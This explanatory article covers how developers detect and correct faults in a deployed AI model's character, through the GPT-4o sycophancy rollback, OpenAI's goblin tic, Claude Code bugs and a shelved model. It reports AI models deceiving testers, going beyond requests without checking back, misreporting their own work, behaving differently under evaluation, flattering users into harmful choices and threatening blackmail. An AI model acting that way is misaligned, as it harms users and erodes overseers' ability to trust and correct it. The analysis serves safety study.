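# Correcting a deployed AI model's character: prompt changes, rollback and retraining

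## What a deployed persona is made of, and who can change it

The persona, or character, of an AI model is the stable pattern of tone, values and habits that it shows users. One model comes across as dry and exact, another as chatty. Companies that run chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok shape these traits on purpose, and many users pick a service because of them. Sometimes the shaping goes wrong, and the model flatters people, insults them, praises a tyrant or works goblins into its metaphors, but nobody notices until it is in use. By then the model may have hundreds of millions of users, and the developer (the company that trained it) has to correct it while they keep using it.

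Developers can correct a deployed model's character in three main ways. They can change the written instructions that accompany each conversation, restore an earlier version of the model, or train the model further. Which of these will work depends on where the fault is and who controls that part of the system.

The problem predates ChatGPT. Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologized, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego, "Sydney", which declared love for users and threatened blackmail, according to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). That time Microsoft kept the service running but restricted it. Taking a chatbot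 offline is tolerable for an experiment on Twitter, but much more disruptive for a product that people use at work every day.

### How training produces a character

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that fix how it responds to any input. Training sets them in two stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. To predict a story well, the model has to keep track of what each person in it knows and wants, and to predict a forum argument, it has to imitate the people arguing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a pretrained model can therefore simulate a great many characters, real and fictional. It has no settled character of its own yet, but a developer can already get it to act as a rough assistant. Marks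 and colleagues cite a 2021 method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the model continue in the same way.

The second stage, post-training, settles on one character and refines it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. One signal may track whether the answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The mix of signals, and how much each one counts, shapes the model's character. Slightly too much credit for pleasing the user may be enough to produce a flatterer,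 even if nobody intends it. OpenAI thinks that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to produce the fawning GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a version, or snapshot, and deploys it. Conversations with users do not change that version. If two people using the same version see different behavior, the difference comes from randomness in how the model generates text or from what the service sends to it.

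### Following one message

Besides the user's question, a service sends the model other text, most importantly the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer or another company running the service places before the conversation. In the Claude apps, it supplies current facts, such as which models the company offers, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page. ChatGPT also has selectable personalities, including Professional, Candid, Quirky and Cynical, which change the style of the answers but not the model's abilities or safety rules, according to OpenAI's help page. A personality can be set by adding text to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that the retired "Nerdy" option added a paragraph that began by describing the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise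 AI mentor".

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT one of the help page's example questions, "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" She has chosen the Cynical personality, and ChatGPT has a stored memory of her asking for serious, professional replies.

The service's code first builds a list of messages and labels each with a role that shows where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for model behavior, defines the roles. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, usually an OpenAI business customer. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages are the model's earlier replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs such as a web search.

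OpenAI trains its models to resolve conflicting instructions by putting a few root rules first, which no message can override, and then following system, developer and user messages in that order. Guidelines come last, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Most rules about tone and style are guidelines, so by design anyone can change much of what people call a model's personality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity sit one level higher, where only an explicit instruction overrides them.

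*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the prompt is assembled for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a model that takes actions through tools over many steps). OpenAI's server puts the system message, the tool descriptions and the instructions for the model at the top, in an order it sets. The server writes only the system message, and the program on the user's machine supplies the other two. These are followed by notes on the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the folder the agent is working in, and the new message. The server turns all this into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces its reply one token at a time.

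In ChatGPT, the Cynical setting would nudge the reply toward the help page's sample, which includes the line "people ghost their own laundry longer than that." The Efficient sample reply to the same question opens with "You are assuming intent from silence." The stored preference for seriousness may override the Cynical setting's sarcasm or tone it down. The model's weights can be the same in all these cases.

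When the user writes back, the model normally receives the whole conversation again. Bolin notes that Codex includes the conversation history in the prompt for every new turn, which is how the model can seem to remember what it said earlier. The history also influences the model's character, since Anthropic reports that a model's traits can drift over a long conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the code drops part of it, and the user may not know which part.

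The code that assembles the model's input can therefore cause a fault of character by itself. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to discard the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Business customers who sent requests directly to the same models saw nothing wrong. Anthropic fixed the bug in software on April 10 without changing the weights or the system prompt, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

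The layers also affect one another, as when a habit from an optional personality setting got into the weights of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained the models to perform the Nerdy personality well, with a reward that applied only when the Nerdy text was present. The reward happened to favor mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that these mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that text.

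### Prompt change, rollback and retraining

A prompt change edits the instructions that the service sends with each request, without changing the model's weights. A rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model or its prompt. Retraining continues the model's training, usually on example answers or by rewarding some answers over others, which changes the weights and produces a new version. Developers can also change pretraining. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI reports alignment improvements at every stage, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

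| Repair | Time to take effect | Running copies it reaches | Reversibility | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Hours or less, once the new text exists | Only products whose requests carry that text | Easy: restore the old text | Developer, for its system prompt; business customers and users, for their own instructions; downloaders, for all of it |
| Rollback of the model | About a day for GPT-4o in 2025 | Hosted copies that the developer switches to the older version | Easy while the newer version is still on file | Developer; business customers, if the older version is still on offer; downloaders who kept the older file |
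| Retraining | Weeks to months | Hosted copies that the developer moves to the new version | Only as a whole, by going back to the version before | Developer; downloaders; business customers, where the developer offers them training |

The retraining time is an estimate based on how often OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which got five major updates in roughly its first year, each with new post-training. Prompt changes are quick to make and to reverse. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026 to make answers shorter, found that it made the code worse, and removed it on April 20. In 2025, xAI removed an instruction from Grok's prompt within days of adding it.

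A change to a system prompt may not reach everyone who uses the model. Business customers connect their own software to a model through an API, which lets them send requests without going through the developer's app. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt of the Claude apps do not apply to its API. If Anthropic corrected a character fault only in that prompt, the fault would remain in every product that other companies had built on the same model.

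New versions also reach customers unevenly. Business customers can use a snapshot to lock in one version and keep its behavior consistent, according to OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page. They can also use the model name chat-latest, which points to whatever version ChatGPT's paying users currently get. OpenAI last moved it to a newer version on November 24, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Customers on chat-latest get ChatGPT's corrections, along with any new faults, when OpenAI updates it. Customers on a snapshot get neither until they switch or OpenAI retires the snapshot. Retirement can be slow. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows six months between notice and shutdown for a group of image models in 2026.

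Users have more control over a persona when part of it is assembled on their own machines. After GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex, then published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. People who download an open-weight model can run and alter its weights, so they have full control over its persona. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers open-weight models from the company, acknowledges that OpenAI can neither add safeguards nor revoke access once attackers have a copy.

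Researchers can also steer a model, which falls between prompting and training. Steering adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity while it writes. Lambert recalls in *An Introduction to Character Training* that Anthropic ran a version of Claude this way for a day in 2024, with one internal feature turned up so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic has also used steering to correct bad traits that two small open models had picked up in training. The traits receded, but the models became less capable.

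### How much each repair depends on the model

The three repairs also differ in what has to be true of the model for them to work, and the table leaves this out.

A rollback works however badly the faulty model follows instructions, because the developer's servers load a different set of weights and send requests there instead. But the developer needs an earlier version without the fault. The goblin habit had been building since GPT-5.1, so no recent version was a good candidate. Rolling back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have given users a milder form of the same habit.

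A prompt change works only as far as the model follows instructions, which it learns to do in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the order of authority in the Model Spec. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment he co-authored, in which researchers gave models personas through system prompts, steering or further training, then told the models to break character. A separate classifier judged which persona the answers still resembled. The prompted personas broke easily, steering gave mixed results, and the trained personas kept showing their traits. The researchers chose the personas, so the experiment did not test whether a prompt can correct an unwanted habit. Still, it suggests that a fault in the weights is more persistent than a correction in the prompt.

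Retraining changes the weights, and it relies on a different assumption, that the model will behave in use as it did in training. But OpenAI warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens because each training example pushes the model toward whatever sort of character would have given that answer, and the developer may misjudge which sort that is. Their main evidence is a set of experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. When the researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer had that broad effect. Someone who sabotages code unasked has a worse character than someone who writes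 insecure code on request. A developer who retrains a flattering model on blunt answers faces the same uncertainty, because those answers could teach it honesty or rudeness.

A model can also behave differently during evaluations than in ordinary use. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, but a model that had learned to stop flattering people when it detected an evaluation would pass its developer's tests and still flatter its users.

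## Noticing that the character has gone wrong

A developer can notice a fault in a model's character during testing or, after release, through user feedback. OpenAI missed the fault in its April 2025 GPT-4o update during testing and recognized it only after the update had reached everyone. It then published an unusually frank description of its checks, which lets readers see why each one failed.

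### Checks before launch

OpenAI first checks a new model with offline evaluations, which don't involve users. Staff run the model on fixed sets of prompts and score the answers for mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Using the same prompts each time lets the company compare one version with the next. But it learns only about the traits it has written tests for, and tests made up of single questions will miss a habit that emerges late in a long conversation.

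Experienced model designers also talk to each candidate in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The designers know the Model Spec well and can notice things that the scores don't measure. But there are few designers, and they cannot tell from a few sessions how often a fault will occur among millions of users. Their impressions are also hard to defend against contrary metrics.

In 2025, safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured deception and hallucination (made-up facts) too, mainly to track progress. A model that flatters users can pass checks aimed at malicious users, because it usually harms well-meaning users who wanted an honest opinion.

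The last step is a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test involves real people with real questions, but it mostly measures whether they like the answers, and people often like flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US agencies, cites Anthropic research in which people often preferred well-written sycophantic answers to accurate ones.

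### The decision to launch

The April update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model's offline results were also generally good, including on behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

Some expert testers said that GPT-4o's behavior felt slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work was part of the launch process yet, and no deployment test measured sycophancy.

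OpenAI had to decide whether to launch when the numbers were good but a few people were uneasy. It launched because the signals from users were positive, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's choice was understandable, since testers will dislike something about almost any new version. But the company could not use the A/B result to settle the testers' doubts, because users would probably have preferred the new model to the old one whether it was better or only more flattering.

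OpenAI could have measured sycophancy directly. Its own Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and Georgetown Law points to two public collections of test questions for sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic.

### How many conversations a test needs

A larger A/B test would not have helped much, as a worked illustration with invented rates shows. Suppose the old model gives a sycophantic reply in 5% of conversations and the new one in 8%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of conversations needed in each group is then:

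n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The first two numbers are the normal-curve values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much each group's result would vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference, so detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many conversations.

This assumes that somebody can recognize a sycophantic reply every time. Suppose instead that an automated grader catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. The measured rates become 8.25% and 10.2%, and the developer needs about 3,450 conversations per group.

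Either number is tiny for a service that had about 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's estimate, so sample size was not the obstacle. OpenAI needed to count sycophantic replies but was counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and more ratings would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

### Signs after launch

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.

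Users had been posting ChatGPT's responses. It had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, according to reports Georgetown Law collected. When another user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

Complaints like these arrive quickly, and the developer does not have to guess what to look for. But users are more likely to report faults that are funny or offensive. One user reported that after an hour of conversation GPT-4o was insisting that the user was a divine messenger, but someone who believed it would have had no reason to complain. Users are also less likely to connect an odd answer with an update they have not heard about, and OpenAI had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

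Production statistics, meaning counts taken across a service's conversations, can reveal a slow change that no single user would notice. OpenAI later counted words to track the spread of its models' habit of mentioning goblins. But someone has to think of the word to count first, and no word reliably identifies sycophancy, since "great idea" may be flattery or a fair judgment.

Automated classifiers come closer to measuring the trait itself. A classifier is a second model that reads a sample of conversations and labels each reply, for instance as sycophantic or not. It can read far more text than a team of people, but it makes mistakes, and when a fault is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. It also often has only the transcript, so it may not be able to tell whether a business plan that the deployed model praised was any good.

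OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was so blatant. Georgetown Law reports that AI experts warn models may become more skillful sycophants, which would make the problem harder to detect. A model that agreed slightly too often, in sensible language, might stay in service for months before anyone noticed.

### Personality as a reason to block a launch

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only rough measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.

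The promise did not specify how much unease among testers would be enough. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI also had not disclosed which internal benchmarks it used to decide whether a model was ready.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behavior. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October but dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

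The problems appeared in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done. According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Some of the problems may have been a side effect of this improvement.

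Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI kept the base model and plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on it while working on these faults.

OpenAI's 2025 list of blocking concerns included deception, so the company acted here as it had said it would. This decision was easier than the one over GPT-4o, because the tests measured the fault and the model scored badly. The harder part of the promise is to hold back a model when it scores well but some testers find it slightly off.

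OpenAI has since described a longer series of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company tests a model's alignment and monitors it closely while only its own staff are using it, and it requires one review before staff get the model and another before the public does. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter requirements slow its releases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the shelving, goes further and proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, when a fault would not yet have reached any customers.

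Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but should not be the one to decide, because holding back a model costs a company money. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to assess new models before release. He also cites serious faults that outside testers found in GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, when it was already on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, though it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

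### Learning from real use

OpenAI argues that it will always discover some faults through use, because it cannot predict every issue. It tests extensively for the severe risks it knows about, but says that for subtle matters such as tone, real use helps it spot problems and learn what matters to people. The way people use a model also changes. A year before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI saw less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it did later, and such advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

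Rare faults also support the argument. If a model did something alarming in one conversation out of 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A popular service can have that many conversations in a few hours.

The objection is that users may be harmed before these faults are found, and most of them never agreed to help find them. Restoring the old version does not undo decisions people have already made on the new version's advice. A Georgetown Law brief describes cases from a *New York Times* investigation of ChatGPT, though it does not link them to the April update. In one, the chatbot told a man to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. Georgetown Law also asks how OpenAI informed users, after the rollback, that they had been talking to a model that validated doubts and urged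 impulsive actions.

OpenAI's argument is persuasive for a fault like the goblins, which hardly anyone would have written a test for in advance and which did little harm. The argument is much weaker for sycophancy, which OpenAI had forbidden in its rulebook, had discussed internally as a risk, and could have measured with public test sets.

Developers can also learn from real use without exposing everyone at once. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 was about five million people, surely enough to produce the same embarrassing screenshots. Instead, the update reached everyone within about a day, and they all had the flattering model while OpenAI worked out what was wrong. A slower rollout would have limited the damage, but only if someone had read the conversations. OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group in its A/B test, and that group's ratings had helped persuade it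 to launch.

The alpha phase partly answers the objection about consent, since its testers volunteer and know the model is unfinished. But people who sign up to test software may not be the ones who ask a chatbot whether to stop taking their medication.

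## Tracing the fault to its cause

After finding a fault in its model, a developer has to work out which layer of the system caused it, and the most obvious explanation may be wrong. When users complained in April 2025 that GPT-4o flattered them, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched it with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies of the two prompts. The older one contained a plausible cause, an instruction to "match the user's vibe", but OpenAI later confirmed that this line was not responsible, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The update had also introduced new weights.

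A developer can guard against this mistake by testing the layers in order. It reproduces the fault, then varies one layer at a time, keeping the others fixed, to see whether the fault changes. If the weights are the cause, it searches the training data and the reward scores for whatever produced the habit.

### Reproducing the fault

To reproduce a fault, the developer needs a set of prompts that bring it out often enough to count, and a baseline to compare the count with. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Identifying one takes repeated observations in comparable contexts, and the best baseline is text written for a similar purpose and audience. Goblins are relevant when a model is helping someone plan a fantasy game, but a model that brings them up while answering a tax question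 probably has a tic.

Finding the cause can take weeks. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. There turned out to be three causes: the bug that discarded the model's reasoning, the prompt line that shortened its answers, and a March 4 change that lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. Each affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one vague decline.

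The bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only in sessions resumed after a long break. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the version that customers had. Confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending in reports or posting specific, reproducible examples online.

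### Crossing old and new weights with old and new prompts

An update often changes the weights and the system prompt together. Comparing only the old service with the new one shows how much worse the fault has become, but not which change caused it. The developer can separate the two effects by running the same questions through all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts. In this illustration, with invented figures, each cell gives the share of replies that a grader judged sycophantic.

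| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 6% | 8% |
| New weights | 19% | 22% |

The share of sycophantic replies has risen 16 points, from 6% to 22%. Most of the rise comes from the new weights, which add 13 points under the old prompt and 14 under the new one. The new prompt adds 2 points with the old weights and 3 with the new ones. Restoring only the old prompt would therefore lower the rate to 19%, while restoring only the old weights would lower it to 8%.

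With 1,000 conversations in each cell, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. The 3-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points and could be due to chance. Averaging the two prompt comparisons gives a difference of 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, which is decent evidence that the prompt has a small effect.

The effect of one change can also depend on the other. An instruction to match the user's tone might have no effect on a blunt model but a large effect on one that has learned to please. The table would then show a high rate in the bottom right cell and low rates in the other three. Neither layer alone would be the cause, and restoring either one would remove the fault.

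If the prompt is responsible, the developer can find the line that caused the fault by ablation, which means removing one line at a time and repeating the test. Anthropic did this in its Claude Code investigation, using a broader set of evaluations than it had run before launch. In one evaluation, the line that limited the length of answers lowered performance by 3% with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Since the line lowered performance with two different sets of weights, Anthropic could reasonably attribute the drop to the prompt. xAI also used ablations in July 2025 to trace offensive posts by Grok to three lines of its instructions, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. However, removing single lines can miss a fault that needs two lines together, and Anthropic says that its length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

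The method extends to other layers, such as the personality setting or stored memories, which OpenAI has seen worsen sycophancy in some cases. Each layer with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so four such layers require 16 tests.

People outside the company can rarely run a crossed test, because they cannot run an old prompt with new weights in someone else's app and often do not know what the old or new prompt contains. Willison had to rely on copies of the prompts that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT.

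### Searching the training

When a test suggests that the fault is in the weights, the developer still does not know which part of the training caused it. To find out, the developer can measure how often the fault appears in versions saved at successive stages of training and see where the rate rises. It can also search the example answers for the fault, and check the reward signals by comparing the scores of answers with and without it.

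Researchers have begun to automate the last of these checks. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that proposes reasons why a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) preferred one answer to another. It then filters these reasons with counterfactual tests, which change the suspected feature and keep the rest of the answer the same. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, the method found six features that a model in training could exploit for higher scores. These features could make an answer look more complete, professional or credible without improving it. A developer could run such a search before training to learn which habits its rewards are likely to encourage.

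### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's account of why its models kept mentioning goblins is the most detailed that a developer has published of tracing a character fault to training. The search began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI decided to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

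With GPT-5.4, a few months later, both staff and users noticed a bigger increase. OpenAI analyzed ChatGPT's traffic again and found that the creatures clustered under the Nerdy personality setting. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the responses' goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how lopsided this was:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

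A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions, on average, as a response under any other setting. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, but this could directly remove at most two thirds of the mentions, because the other third came from conversations in which nobody had chosen it.

The clustering could have had causes other than training. The Nerdy prompt asked for "playful use of language", which might by itself lead to a few mentions of goblins, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy more than others do. But the mentions seemed to increase from one model release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

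OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without those words, so differences between tasks could not explain a difference in score. The reward signal that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, which gave higher scores to the creature answers in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were, but even a slight preference can establish a habit when training applies it repeatedly.

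This explained the goblin mentions under Nerdy but not the matching rise elsewhere, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI found that rise by tracking the two groups separately during training. Two groups can grow at similar rates from very different starting levels. For example, if mentions under Nerdy doubled from 8% of answers to 16%, mentions elsewhere might have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Few users would notice that smaller increase, but it would add up across a service as large as ChatGPT.

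OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit. The reward favored a playful style, and some playful answers mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention them more often during training. OpenAI then used some of its models' answers as examples in later training, which made the model even more likely to use the word. When OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

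GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add a line to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions. The habit evidently no longer depended on the setting. It is unclear from GPT-5.5 whether the reward or the recycled answers mattered more, because both may have affected its training.

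OpenAI said cautiously that "the evidence suggests" the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. A more direct test would be to train two models identically except for that one reward and compare how often each mentioned goblins. OpenAI has not reported such a test, which would be expensive at the scale of its models.

### Testing the spread in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied the same kind of spread in two small open models. They trained each copy of a model to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, then tested it under other prompts. Some copies mentioned goblins everywhere, while others hardly ever did so outside the prompt they were trained on.

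Zhao and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, the one it shows without special instructions. If the prompt is close to the default, in their view, training changes a part of the model that all its personas share. They estimated closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt before training. The goblin habit and three others tended to spread less when the training prompt was farther from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

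By this measure, the Nerdy habit should have stayed mostly within the Nerdy persona. After goblin training under persona prompts alone, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the prompt used in training and in 0.4% under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. That first round produced mentions in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, and the persona training then raised the figure by more than 20 points, to 68.0%.

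This fits OpenAI's feedback loop, since if recycled answers had already put some goblins into the default persona, the effect of a reward under Nerdy could have spread more easily. But the comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues trained on example answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI used a reward that only tended to score such answers higher. A habit that appears in 0.4% of answers outside its setting may also be enough to explain what OpenAI saw, because OpenAI reported how fast the mentions grew there, not how common they were.

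### The cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy changed over several days. After McLaughlin pointed to the system message, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's longer account of May 2, 2025 described how this could have happened in training.

OpenAI believes the update's changes, including the new signal from users' thumbs ratings, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers.

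A calculation with invented scores shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when the ratings make up one third of the total. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight toward pleasing the user would therefore pass separate tests, but combining them would train the model to flatter.

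OpenAI called its account an "early assessment". It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers part of the mechanism from OpenAI's post. He thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict users' ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always improves on the simplest one first, and pleasing people is simpler than being right. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, as is always the case with thumbs ratings.

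Reporting later in 2025 was more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They write that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update, known internally as HH, and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They don't describe the evidence for that finding, so it makes OpenAI's account somewhat more credible but doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

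They also report that the version OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was itself sycophantic. The new reward signal cannot explain this earlier sycophancy, which was present before the jump in April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible source for the earlier part. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the published version from each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or protected a user's self-image when giving advice. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after the next stage, which trains on people's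 or models' preferences between answers. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Yang and colleagues then scored samples of the training data by how strongly each activated the model's internal pattern for sycophancy. Example answers and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers. Within the preference data, the answers marked as better scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three models. So preferences do push toward flattery, as OpenAI says they can, but they added little to the sycophancy these models already had.

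These results are compatible with OpenAI's account, because OpenAI was explaining a sudden rise between two versions of one model, while Yang and colleagues were measuring where sycophancy comes from in general. GPT-4o is also much larger than their models, and a signal built from millions of users' ratings differs from the preference data they studied. Some of their example answers came from commercial models that had already had preference training, so those answers may have reflected human preferences from the start. But if GPT-4o was similar to their models, removing the thumbs signal would have reversed the April jump and left much of the older sycophancy in the weights.

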